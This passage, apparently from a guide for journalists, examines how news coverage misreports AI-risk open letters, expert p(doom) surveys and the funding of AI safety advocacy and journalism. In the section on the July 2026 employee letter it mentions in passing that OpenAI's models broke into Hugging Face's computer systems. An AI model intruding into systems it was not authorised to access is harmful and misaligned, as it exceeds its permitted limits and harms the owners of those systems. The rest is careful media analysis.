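The second document contained few details to dispute. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, says, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't say how AI might cause extinction, how likely this is, when it might happen or what anyone should do. A news report reproduced on the website techyes explains that the 22-word statement was "trimmed short" to be as broadly acceptable as possible.

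The first two names on the list were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both university professors. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) attributes the warning to executives in its headline, although its first sentence also mentions researchers and other experts. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. That question is reasonable for Altman, who sells AI, but makes much less sense for a retired professor. Attributing the warning only to executives therefore makes the suspicion seem more justified than it is.

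Other reports exaggerated how closely the signers agreed. The headline of *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, from Australia's ABC, stays close to the statement, but the article describes the biggest creators of AI as "screaming in unison". Time called the statement their "most unified statement yet" about existential risk, which is defensible because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed it. Fortune (2023) wrote that experts saw a threat "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics", the same mistake The Independent made in its headline.

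The big developers were not united. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a LessWrong post announcing the statement, lists executives from Microsoft and Google among the signers, "but notably not Meta", and doesn't explain why. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, argued against the claim that AI poses an existential threat in the Munk Debate three weeks later, so a reporter who had called him could have printed at least one reason.

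The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* urged companies and governments to confront the risk of extinction while also grappling with present harms such as misinformation and malicious use. The signers had no shared plan for either. Altman and Amodei signed the one-sentence statement, and Hendrycks's organisation published it. By November 2026 the three men wanted different limits on AI, but all of them could have signed the statement again without changing their positions.

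### The letter that said AI was not a threat

In July 2023 BCS, a British professional body for computing, published a reply with more than 1,300 signatures. It said that AI was not an existential threat and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it. It also called for professional standards, a code of conduct and properly funded regulation.

Improve the News, a site founded by Max Tegmark, collects news stories and sets out competing interpretations of each. It headlined its story about the letter "Open Letter: AI 'Not a Threat to Humanity'". The headline omits the letter's word "existential" and its condition about making the right decisions. Someone who thinks AI won't wipe out humanity but could badly damage democracy might sign the letter and still reject the headline.

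The site gives three "narratives" below the headline. In one, AI deserves hope and careful management. In another, AI could soon outsmart humanity. In the "techno-skeptic" one, both doomsayers and optimists feed unfounded hype. Three interpretations are better than two, but the site doesn't attribute any of them to a person, so readers can't tell which signers, if any, would accept each one. The second narrative also treats AI outsmarting humanity, fake news and cybercrime as one worry.

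A story that divides the debate into two camps presents the BCS letter as the other side's answer to the pause letter, so readers may suppose that the BCS signers oppose regulation. However, their views on regulation had a lot in common with those of Vardi, who signed the pause letter but told the MIT students that "doomsday is not upon us" and that regulation can help the market by creating trust. If they had been asked only about rules for AI companies, he and the BCS signers might have been in the same camp.

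### Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The conditions are separate, so a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would remain prohibited if the public did not want it.

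The list of signers was politically mixed. It included Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, evangelical leaders, Hinton and Bengio. Most headlines dealt with the request in a word or two:

- "Call for AI Superintelligence Ban" is the second half of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The article adds that the ban would last until the technology was safe, but its summary of the request gives the scientific condition and not the public one.
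- The Daily Beast had the "godfathers of AI" warning that superintelligence could trigger human extinction. In the statement, extinction comes last in an introductory list of concerns that begins with people becoming economically obsolete.
- Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, wrote that the signers wanted a "global halt", then quoted the request with both conditions.

The organisers' own press release merges separate positions almost as clearly as the headlines do. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a copy of the release that now carries a later date, quotes Tegmark saying that "experts want to ban it". Further down, it quotes Stuart Russell, one of those experts, saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only requires adequate safety measures.

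The release also shows that signers wanted different futures. Bengio describes what scientists must work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The historian Yuval Noah Harari considers superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore considers building it immoral as well. Bengio treats the conditions as work to be done, but Harari and Moore see no good reason to build superintelligence even if those conditions are met.

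The signers did not agree on what they wanted to prohibit. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. One signer, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, said that technology companies use the word to mean AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads". A ban based on the statement's definition would leave much of what he described legal.

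A report on this statement should make clear that people who agree on little else agreed on one restriction, which is rare and worth a headline. Readers also need to know that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who all signed the extinction sentence in 2023, are not among the names in the press release. Anyone who reads only that scientists and celebrities want to ban superintelligence might assume that the people building it have no objection.

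### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

More than 1,100 employees of AI developers published the fourth document, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees write that companies may be close to automating AI research, that society "may need the option to buy time", and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

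The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signers, of whom 267 were anonymous, and 70 public comments. The comments make it unusually easy to compare what people signed with what they think:

| Signer | Employer | Comment |
|---|---|---|
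| Micah Carroll | OpenAI | An international slowdown or an indefinite ban may soon be urgent |
| David Clyde | OpenAI | Afraid of every path he can see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future |
| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | The pace is not dangerous yet, but it could become so |
| John Schulman | Thinking Machines | Labs should start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved |
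| Luke Drago | Thinking Machines | Many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power |
| Danny Sawyer | Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, so it needs careful planning |
| Dylan Moore | OpenAI | The option should exist, and the US should keep its lead |

Carroll and Sawyer have nearly opposite opinions about slowing AI down, but the request suits both. Carroll wants the tools because he expects to need them, while Sawyer fears that without them governments will improvise something worse in a crisis.

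Some people outside the companies disliked this breadth. Soares, who had signed the pause letter in 2023, thought the new one was "softpedaling". He objected to the phrase "address emerging risks" because he suspected readers would take it to mean models breaking into other companies' computers, when some signers meant machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the organisers were right to make it so, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signers.

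Others doubted the signers' motives. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, responds in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed because he agrees with the statement, that the signers he knows are sincere, and that some critics may allege hype or regulatory capture because the alternative frightens them. He can vouch only for the signers he knows, though most of the critics could vouch for fewer.

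### How "pace" became "slow down" and "pause"

Mowshowitz thinks the letter succeeded partly because the signers asked for preparations rather than immediate action, and because they wrote "pace" where earlier campaigns had written "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". He complains that opponents ignored both distinctions, as did many journalists who did not object to the letter.

The Criminal Law Library Blog's *Pacing the Frontier* lists the Washington Post's headline as "OpenAI, Anthropic ask U.S. government to consider slowing down AI". This attributed the employees' request to their companies, which is partly excusable because both companies had endorsed it. It also changed the request from building tools for a slowdown to considering whether to use them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses "slowdown" in its headline, then "an AI pause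 or pacing mechanism", then a framework for "throttling" development. The web address of Fortune's article (2026) includes "ai slowdown plan", although the article's first sentence carefully describes tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". Notebookcheck also kept that condition in its text but left it out of its headline.

Quoting a letter doesn't always make a headline more accurate. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) quotes the letter's phrase but omits "tools", so the government seems to be the one setting the pace. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* doesn't quote the letter but is more accurate, because "a way to" preserves the difference between being able to slow development and actually slowing it.

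Replacing "pace" with "slow down" changes the meaning little. The letter mentions buying time, and an international agreement would be unnecessary if AI companies were meant to continue at full speed. Signers also used the phrase. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". "Pause" is less fair, since the letter never asks for one and at least one signer promised to fight a permanent pause. The most serious error is leaving out the condition. Readers told only that AI workers want to slow AI down will think Hadfield considers today's pace dangerous, but he says he doesn't.

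The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* separates the letter's position from the views of individual signers. It explains that the letter "doesn't call for a stop or a pause", and reports the doubts of Sawyer, Schulman and another signer under a subheading saying that the signers disagree with each other.

The meaning of "pacing" kept changing after July. On 4 September, three state lawmakers called on the labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed arrangement for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). A week later, Amodei's essay used "pace" to mean raising models' abilities more slowly. A reporter who wrote in October that over a thousand AI employees had "called for pacing" would have been using the word from the employees' letter with its September meaning, and so attributing to them a demand they had not made.

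### Quoting the request, asking signers and naming absentees

The easiest improvement is to quote the sentence that contains the main request or claim. In the four documents, that sentence has between 22 and 30 words, at most 5% of a 600-word article. It can still mislead if it is as open to interpretation as the one about extinction, so reporters often need to add what the signers did not ask for. The Decoder did that in under ten words.

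**Asking signers why they signed** takes longer. About one in four people replied to the MIT students over three weeks, so a reporter who emails a dozen signers might get three replies, and probably fewer by the same evening. Employees may also need their company's permission to talk. When signers have published comments, a reporter can read 70 of them in perhaps half an hour, and quoting two short ones adds about 40 words to the article. The reporter should choose two that conflict, and remember that only about 6% of the signers on the July list had commented.

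Reporters can easily name people who did not sign a letter or statement, but explaining why takes more work. Someone may be missing because they disagree, because nobody asked them or because a lawyer advised against it. Reporters should give a reason only if the person has stated one, which may take a phone call to find out and 25 words to report.

A count of signers can show that they were a minority of a company's staff, but not that the majority disagreed. One observer whom Mowshowitz quotes divided the July signers by the companies' staff numbers on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its AI lab. The staff numbers include people who don't build AI, and the count of signers dates from the first day.

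All three fit into a short news item:

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government on Tuesday to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown now. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks a slowdown may soon be urgent, while Danny Sawyer of Google fears that pacing could do more harm than good. Nate Soares of the research group MIRI, who was not eligible to sign, thinks the letter understates the danger.

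## Reporting probabilities and expert surveys

Reporters covering AI risk who find "danger" too vague often ask for a number, usually a p(doom), which is a person's stated probability that AI will lead to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Numbers are attractive for headlines because they are short and easy to compare. But two people who both say 10% may be answering different questions, and one survey can produce several correct figures that seem to contradict each other.

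### What a p(doom) figure leaves open

Prominent computer scientists give very different estimates of p(doom). Field, whose survey looked for clusters in experts' beliefs, cites Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero. Yampolskiy and LeCun would disagree under any definition of doom, but the definition matters much more for people whose estimates fall between theirs.

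"Doom" may mean human extinction, or a future in which people survive but permanently lose power over their own affairs. Christiano's 50% is for AI taking control, so reporting it as a 50% chance of extinction would change his claim. Other experts use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a market crash that caused no deaths could count.

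A reported probability also needs a time period. The text of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) makes clear that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the next decade, but the summary above it says "this decade", which would leave only about four years. Someone who puts the risk at 10% in every decade expects a risk of about 65% over a century, and is far more alarmed than someone who puts it at 10% for the whole century.

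Many estimates also depend on a condition. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that anyone will ever build superintelligence, and a 40% chance that it would destroy humanity if built. With the same beliefs, she would give a p(doom) of 40% if a reporter asked her to assume that superintelligence is built, and 10% if the reporter asked without that assumption.

It can be hard to tell whether a speaker is making a forecast or expressing worry. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He seems to have meant that the danger is too large to ignore, not that he had calculated a figure.

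Heidy Khlaaf objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* to putting probabilities on human extinction, because scientific claims must be possible to disprove. If humanity is still here in 2036, someone who gave a 10% chance of extinction by then can truthfully reply that they gave survival a 90% chance.

### Three true headlines from ten answers

Even when everyone answers the same question, a reporter has to decide how to summarise the answers. Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. These answers, in per cent, are invented:

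0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 50, 90

The median is the middle of the list. With ten answers it lies halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which are both 5, so the median is 5%. The mean is the total (173) divided by ten, or 17.3%. A reporter can also choose a threshold and count the people who reach it. Four of the ten, or 40%, gave at least 10%. Each figure supports a headline:

- "Researchers put chance of AI extinction at 5%" uses the median. Only two of the ten said 5%. Readers won't learn that two people saw no risk at all, or that two thought extinction at least as likely as not.
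- "Researchers see 17% chance of AI extinction on average" uses the mean. Nobody gave an answer close to 17%. The two most worried people account for 140 of the 173 points, and the mean of the other eight is about 4%.
- "Four in ten researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI extinction" uses the threshold. It leaves out the majority, who gave 5% or less, and treats the person who said 10% like the person who said 90%.

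A reporter's choice of threshold can change the story. Six of the ten researchers gave 5% or more and six gave 5% or less, so a reporter could say "most researchers" in describing either group. The exact wording also matters, since four gave at least 10% but only two gave more than 10%.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known statistic of this kind is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. It comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, led by Katja Grace. The team contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%. In the questionnaire, AI Impacts warned of "substantial uncertainties" and asked people for their best guesses.

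One question asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. A quarter of respondents gave it zero, and 48% gave it at least 10%.

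*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 559 people answered this question. About 270 of them, the 48%, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes of which extinction was one example.

Grace (2022) thought in retrospect that "extremely bad" was ambiguous, so the 2022 survey also included two more explicit questions, each put to a random group of respondents. One asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly permanent and severe way. The median of 149 answers was 5%. The other asked about the same outcome as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median of 162 answers was 10%.

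In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, used the second result in a widely watched talk called "The A.I. Dilemma". They said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because of their inability to control AI. Later that month they and Yuval Noah Harari repeated the figure in a New York Times essay. The essay kept the survey question's mention of disempowerment but left out loss of control, and said that half of more than 700 people had given this answer. Only 162 people had answered the question, so half was about 81. Melanie Mitchell pointed out the small number of respondents in April 2023, but the larger number kept appearing. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), an academic paper, attributes the survey's 5% median to "738 AI experts", although it came from 559.

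The small groups were chosen at random from the respondents, so they should resemble the rest. With 162 answers, chance could still move a percentage by about eight points in either direction. The phrase "half of AI researchers" is a more serious problem, because the survey covered authors at two conferences and more than four in five of those contacted did not reply.

### The 2023 survey and its headlines

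AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals in 2023, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. The question about the five outcomes was answered by 2,704 people. The share who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in the previous survey to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. But answers to the explicit questions about extinction hardly changed. Depending on the question, a reporter could have written that researchers were becoming less afraid or that nothing had changed.

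News coverage focused mostly on the 5% median, and several outlets described it wrongly. IT Brew (2024) called it the "average estimate", and IFLScience called it the mean, which was 16.2%. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened by reporting a 5% chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, but the median for the question about loss of control was 10%.

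TIME avoided these mistakes by writing that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes". The words "similarly severe outcomes" matter because, as Grace wrote in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, it isn't clear how much of the probability her respondents put on literal extinction and how much on other disasters. She thinks there is some evidence that extinction's share is low.

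The researchers' own wording also caused some confusion. Grace and colleagues wrote that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but their chart shows people who gave 10% or more. Many people choose round numbers, so the two groups could differ a lot in size. IFLScience quoted the sentence unchanged.

### The fourth survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It removed people whom it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Coverage of the new survey could easily suggest a sudden rise in fear:

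| Survey | Invited | Response rate | Median, extinction or similar from "future AI advances" | Mean for the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 4,271 | 17% | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | About 20,000 | 15% | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 10% | 10% | 18.3% |

"Researchers' fear of AI doom doubles" would be true of the median, but the mean rose by only about two points. In the invented answers, if the two people who said 5% had said 10%, the median would have doubled to 10% while the mean rose from 17.3% to 18.3%. Because most people answer in round numbers, the median can jump when a fairly small group moves from one round number to the next.

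When the team combined the three versions of the extinction question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. So "half" is now a fair description of the people who answered. Portfolio's teaser says that half of *AI researchers* hold this view, although its article explains that the sample doesn't represent the whole field. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers were about 21 months old when they became news in September 2026.

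Reporters should check even the organisers' description of a survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the fourth survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the third.

A headline about extinction leaves out most of what the respondents said about the pace of AI progress and other risks. Portfolio reports that they were divided on pace, with 34% most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progress were slower over the next five years, 34% if it were faster and 29% if it stayed the same. More of them worried about false information (83%) than about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%).

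Adding two groups together can also create apparent agreement. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured "slowing or stopping" the most advanced AI development. That majority combines people who might support Amodei's proposal with people who might prefer Hendrycks's.

### Objections and the organisers' replies

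People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely does extra work for strangers who email her. She suspects that junior researchers and people keen to be heard reply more often. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

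Grace replies that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and that AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few left when they saw the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave the same median as everyone else, 5%.

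People who had hardly considered the question gave the same typical answer as the whole group. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result, but it also makes the result less useful as a forecast. Nobody knows what the 85% who did not take part would have said, and a different group can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% band when researchers put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard about AI's existential risk.

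Other critics object to the questions. Dietterich complained that some required people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher believes. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions about extinction did not specify how extinction would happen.

Grace's main defence is that AI Impacts asked about such outcomes in four ways in 2023 and always got a median of 5% or 10%. This shows that small changes in wording have little effect, but larger changes can matter a great deal. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and others, in which college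 graduates saw examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, before they estimated the risk from AI. Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

Grace doubts that respondents who say 5% mean a tiny chance. A person who thinks the chance is one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and people who have thought more about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. Both points are reasonable, but if a few examples can have such an effect even once, the exact percentage deserves less attention than the fact that many researchers don't dismiss the risk.

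The respondents' record as forecasters is also weak. BreezyScroll quotes the philosopher Émile Torres as saying that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record". Grace and colleagues themselves say their respondents have no known skill at forecasting. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Less than three years later, the Los Angeles Times reported that people were using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades. The comparison is loose because the survey gave the famously hard Millennium Prize problems as its example, but it suggests that the respondents underestimated how fast AI would progress. It doesn't show whether their estimates of extinction risk are too low or too high.

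Forecasts about the near future are easier to judge. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete a 3.4-hour software task with 80% success. Anyone can check that forecast in January 2027, which isn't possible with an estimate of the probability of extinction.

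Grace accepts that the figures are rough guesses. She defends asking for them because people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. The surveys are much better evidence that some people in the field are worried than they are for any particular probability.

### What a short report can include

A few sentences are enough to give the question, the number of people who answered it, the spread of answers and one person at each end:

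AI Impacts, a research project on AI's future, asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Of the 1,489 who answered in December 2024, 51% put the chance at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher. About one in ten of the researchers invited replied. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, thinks the chance is effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville puts it at 99%.

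This takes about 85 words, a seventh of a 600-word article. Naming two people shows how far apart experts can be, but readers may assume that researchers are evenly split between their views. If there is room for a third person, it should be someone who says 5% or 10%.

In a headline, "Half of surveyed AI researchers" is only one word longer than "Half of AI researchers". "Catastrophe" is less exact than the survey's wording but better than "extinction", which covers only part of what the researchers were estimating.

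Reporting the survey question also prevents a mistake that is otherwise hard to notice. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer, 23%, was a prediction of the panel's opinions. The institute first reported it as the probability of the scenario and later corrected itself, but Wladawsky-Berger (2025) had repeated on his blog that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of the scenario.

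A reporter quoting one person's p(doom) can ask what exactly would happen, by when, on what assumptions, and how the person arrived at the number. Many people will have no good answer to the last question, and that is worth reporting. An article headlined "Hinton: 10% chance AI kills everyone" should add that he was talking about the next decade and said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

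## Reporting funding, publicity work and claims of a coordinated campaign

A reporter can describe five people's views accurately and still blur the differences between them by suggesting that one organisation is behind all five. Opponents of AI regulation allege that a few rich donors fund the alarm about AI, while critics of the AI companies allege that the alarm is the companies' own marketing. Both allegations start from real payments and friendships. But an article can document these ties without giving any evidence of an agreed plan, which a claim of coordination requires.

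### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A shared funder | A donor liked what each recipient was doing and could stop paying for it | Whether the donor chose the work, and whether the recipients agree with each other |
| Shared staff | People know each other and have probably exchanged ideas | Whether they still agree, or act for a former employer |
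| A shared publicist | Someone helped each client reach journalists | Whether the clients want the same thing, or have ever met |
| Matching texts or timing | One person copied another, or both reacted to the same event | Which of these happened |
| An agreed plan | The people in it decided to act together for some purpose | Whether anyone else took part, and whether what they say is true |

Evidence of a plan could be a contract, a message, the minutes of a meeting or the testimony of someone who took part. The other items in the table are only reasons to look for such evidence.

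Several links between organizations can be weaker evidence of coordination than they appear, because they often have the same cause. If a donor supports two charities, their staff may meet at the donor's events and move from one charity to the other, and one charity may recommend its publicist to the other. A reporter who treats the shared donor, staff and publicist as three separate pieces of evidence is counting the same link three times.

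A publicity plan is evidence only about the people and actions it covers. Charities and trade unions plan their publicity too, and a coordinated message can be true.

### Politico and the advisers in Washington

In October 2023 Politico published an article headlined "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington". It described how the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service paid fellows to work on AI in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon. Open Philanthropy manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has ties to Anthropic.

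Politico had good evidence that the fellows shared a funder and, since Horizon paid them all, something close to an employer. This mattered to readers because the fellows were advising people who might regulate Anthropic and its competitors. It is fair to call people who hold the same fellowship a "network", but saying they "took over Washington" would need evidence that they pushed for the same policies and that officials adopted them.

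Horizon says that it takes no positions on policy and that the host offices direct the fellows' work. This answers the suggestion that donors were giving orders, but donors could still have influence without instructing anyone if the programme selected fellows who already shared their worries. A reporter could have tested this by asking several offices what their fellows had advised on the same bill.

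Almost three years later, the Understanding AI newsletter article *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* still considered it unlikely that any AI legislation would pass before the end of 2026. That is some evidence against a takeover, though advisers can also influence agencies and executive orders.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* adds that Horizon's fellows sometimes work on policy that affects the goals of effective altruists. The same is true of anyone who works on AI policy, including people who want less of it.

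### The Tarbell Center's donors and rules

Some of the same money pays for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which opened in 2022, pays reporters, mostly early in their careers, to cover AI in a newsroom for several months. Bloomberg, Time, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and NBC News have hosted its fellows.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $25,993,457 from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026:

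| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund, an effective altruist fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven others | About $39,000 | 0.2% |

Tarbell therefore depends heavily on one donor. Manifund classifies it in the database under "AI governance, policy, and advocacy", though Tarbell calls its work independent journalism. The classification suggests that some AI safety donors see reporting as a way to further their cause.

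Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, describes two firewalls, one between the donors and the centre's work and one between the centre and the newsrooms. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Tarbell also names every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. People at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows, though none would say so on the record.

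These rules protect individual articles from interference, but a funder can obey all of them and still affect coverage by deciding how many people report on AI and who they are. The Washington Examiner points out that, a month before announcing large layoffs, NBC News took on a fellow whose salary Tarbell paid.

### Do funded reporters write differently?

The number of fellows rose from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025. The Washington Examiner reviewed what the 2025 group had published and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics, and that even fellows who wrote about AI's benefits often wrote negative articles.

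The newspaper did not compare the fellows with other reporters who cover AI, so readers can't tell whether the pattern comes from Tarbell or from the subject. Critical coverage doesn't require Tarbell's money, since Vicsek and colleagues found plenty of it in American newspapers in the year to June 2022, but their finding doesn't show whether Tarbell has since added to the criticism.

The choice of topics is weak evidence for another reason. The review lists articles about deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use, and describes many of the fellows' angles as popular with effective altruists. But these are present harms, which Lennard and others say talk of extinction pushes aside, so the review attributes the critics' concerns to the group they criticise.

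Neither the Washington Examiner nor Tarbell cites a study that compares fellows with other reporters. A good study would match articles by outlet, subject and month, and hide the reporters' names from the people judging the articles. It would also need to examine what the fellows wrote before Tarbell paid them, because the centre may choose people who are already worried about AI. With only 16 fellows spread over many outlets, the study would probably miss a small difference.

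So far the only evidence is people's impressions. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell, writes on Manifund that its reporters had read his papers and asked more critical questions than most journalists, though he is hardly a neutral judge. Tani doubts that editors should accept the arrangement but credits the fellows with real scoops, including some that were critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

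### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. OpenAI privately complained to NBC about who had paid for the story. The Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations in the story, was also a Tarbell donor. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

OpenAI had a point, because a reader weighing a dispute between a company and a non-profit should know that the non-profit gave money to the organization that pays the reporter. But the connection doesn't make the reporting wrong, and Tani writes that the company's frustration was not with the reporting. Crosson accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the story "instead of addressing the factual findings".

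The disclosure also shows how a true statement about funding can mislead readers about its size. The Future of Life Institute supplied under 1% of Tarbell's money, and a reader who saw only its name would not learn that another donor supplied 89%.

It's hard to find people without ties like this. Tani disclosed that Semafor, his employer, had briefly had a Tarbell fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work. A media ethics expert declined to comment to him because of ties to one of the organisations. Naina Bajekal, the communications director who answered for Coefficient Giving, used to be executive editor of Time, which has had four Tarbell fellows. Her past job links the foundation and the magazine, but it isn't evidence that she had any part in choosing the fellows.

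Tani also mentions that the critical article in the Washington Examiner appeared around the time he began asking about Tarbell. He gives no evidence beyond this timing that OpenAI or its allies arranged the article, though some readers will conclude that they did. Timing alone is equally weak evidence of coordination by OpenAI and by effective altruists. The Examiner's reporters may have heard that a competitor was working on the same story.

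### The dispute over TIME's cover

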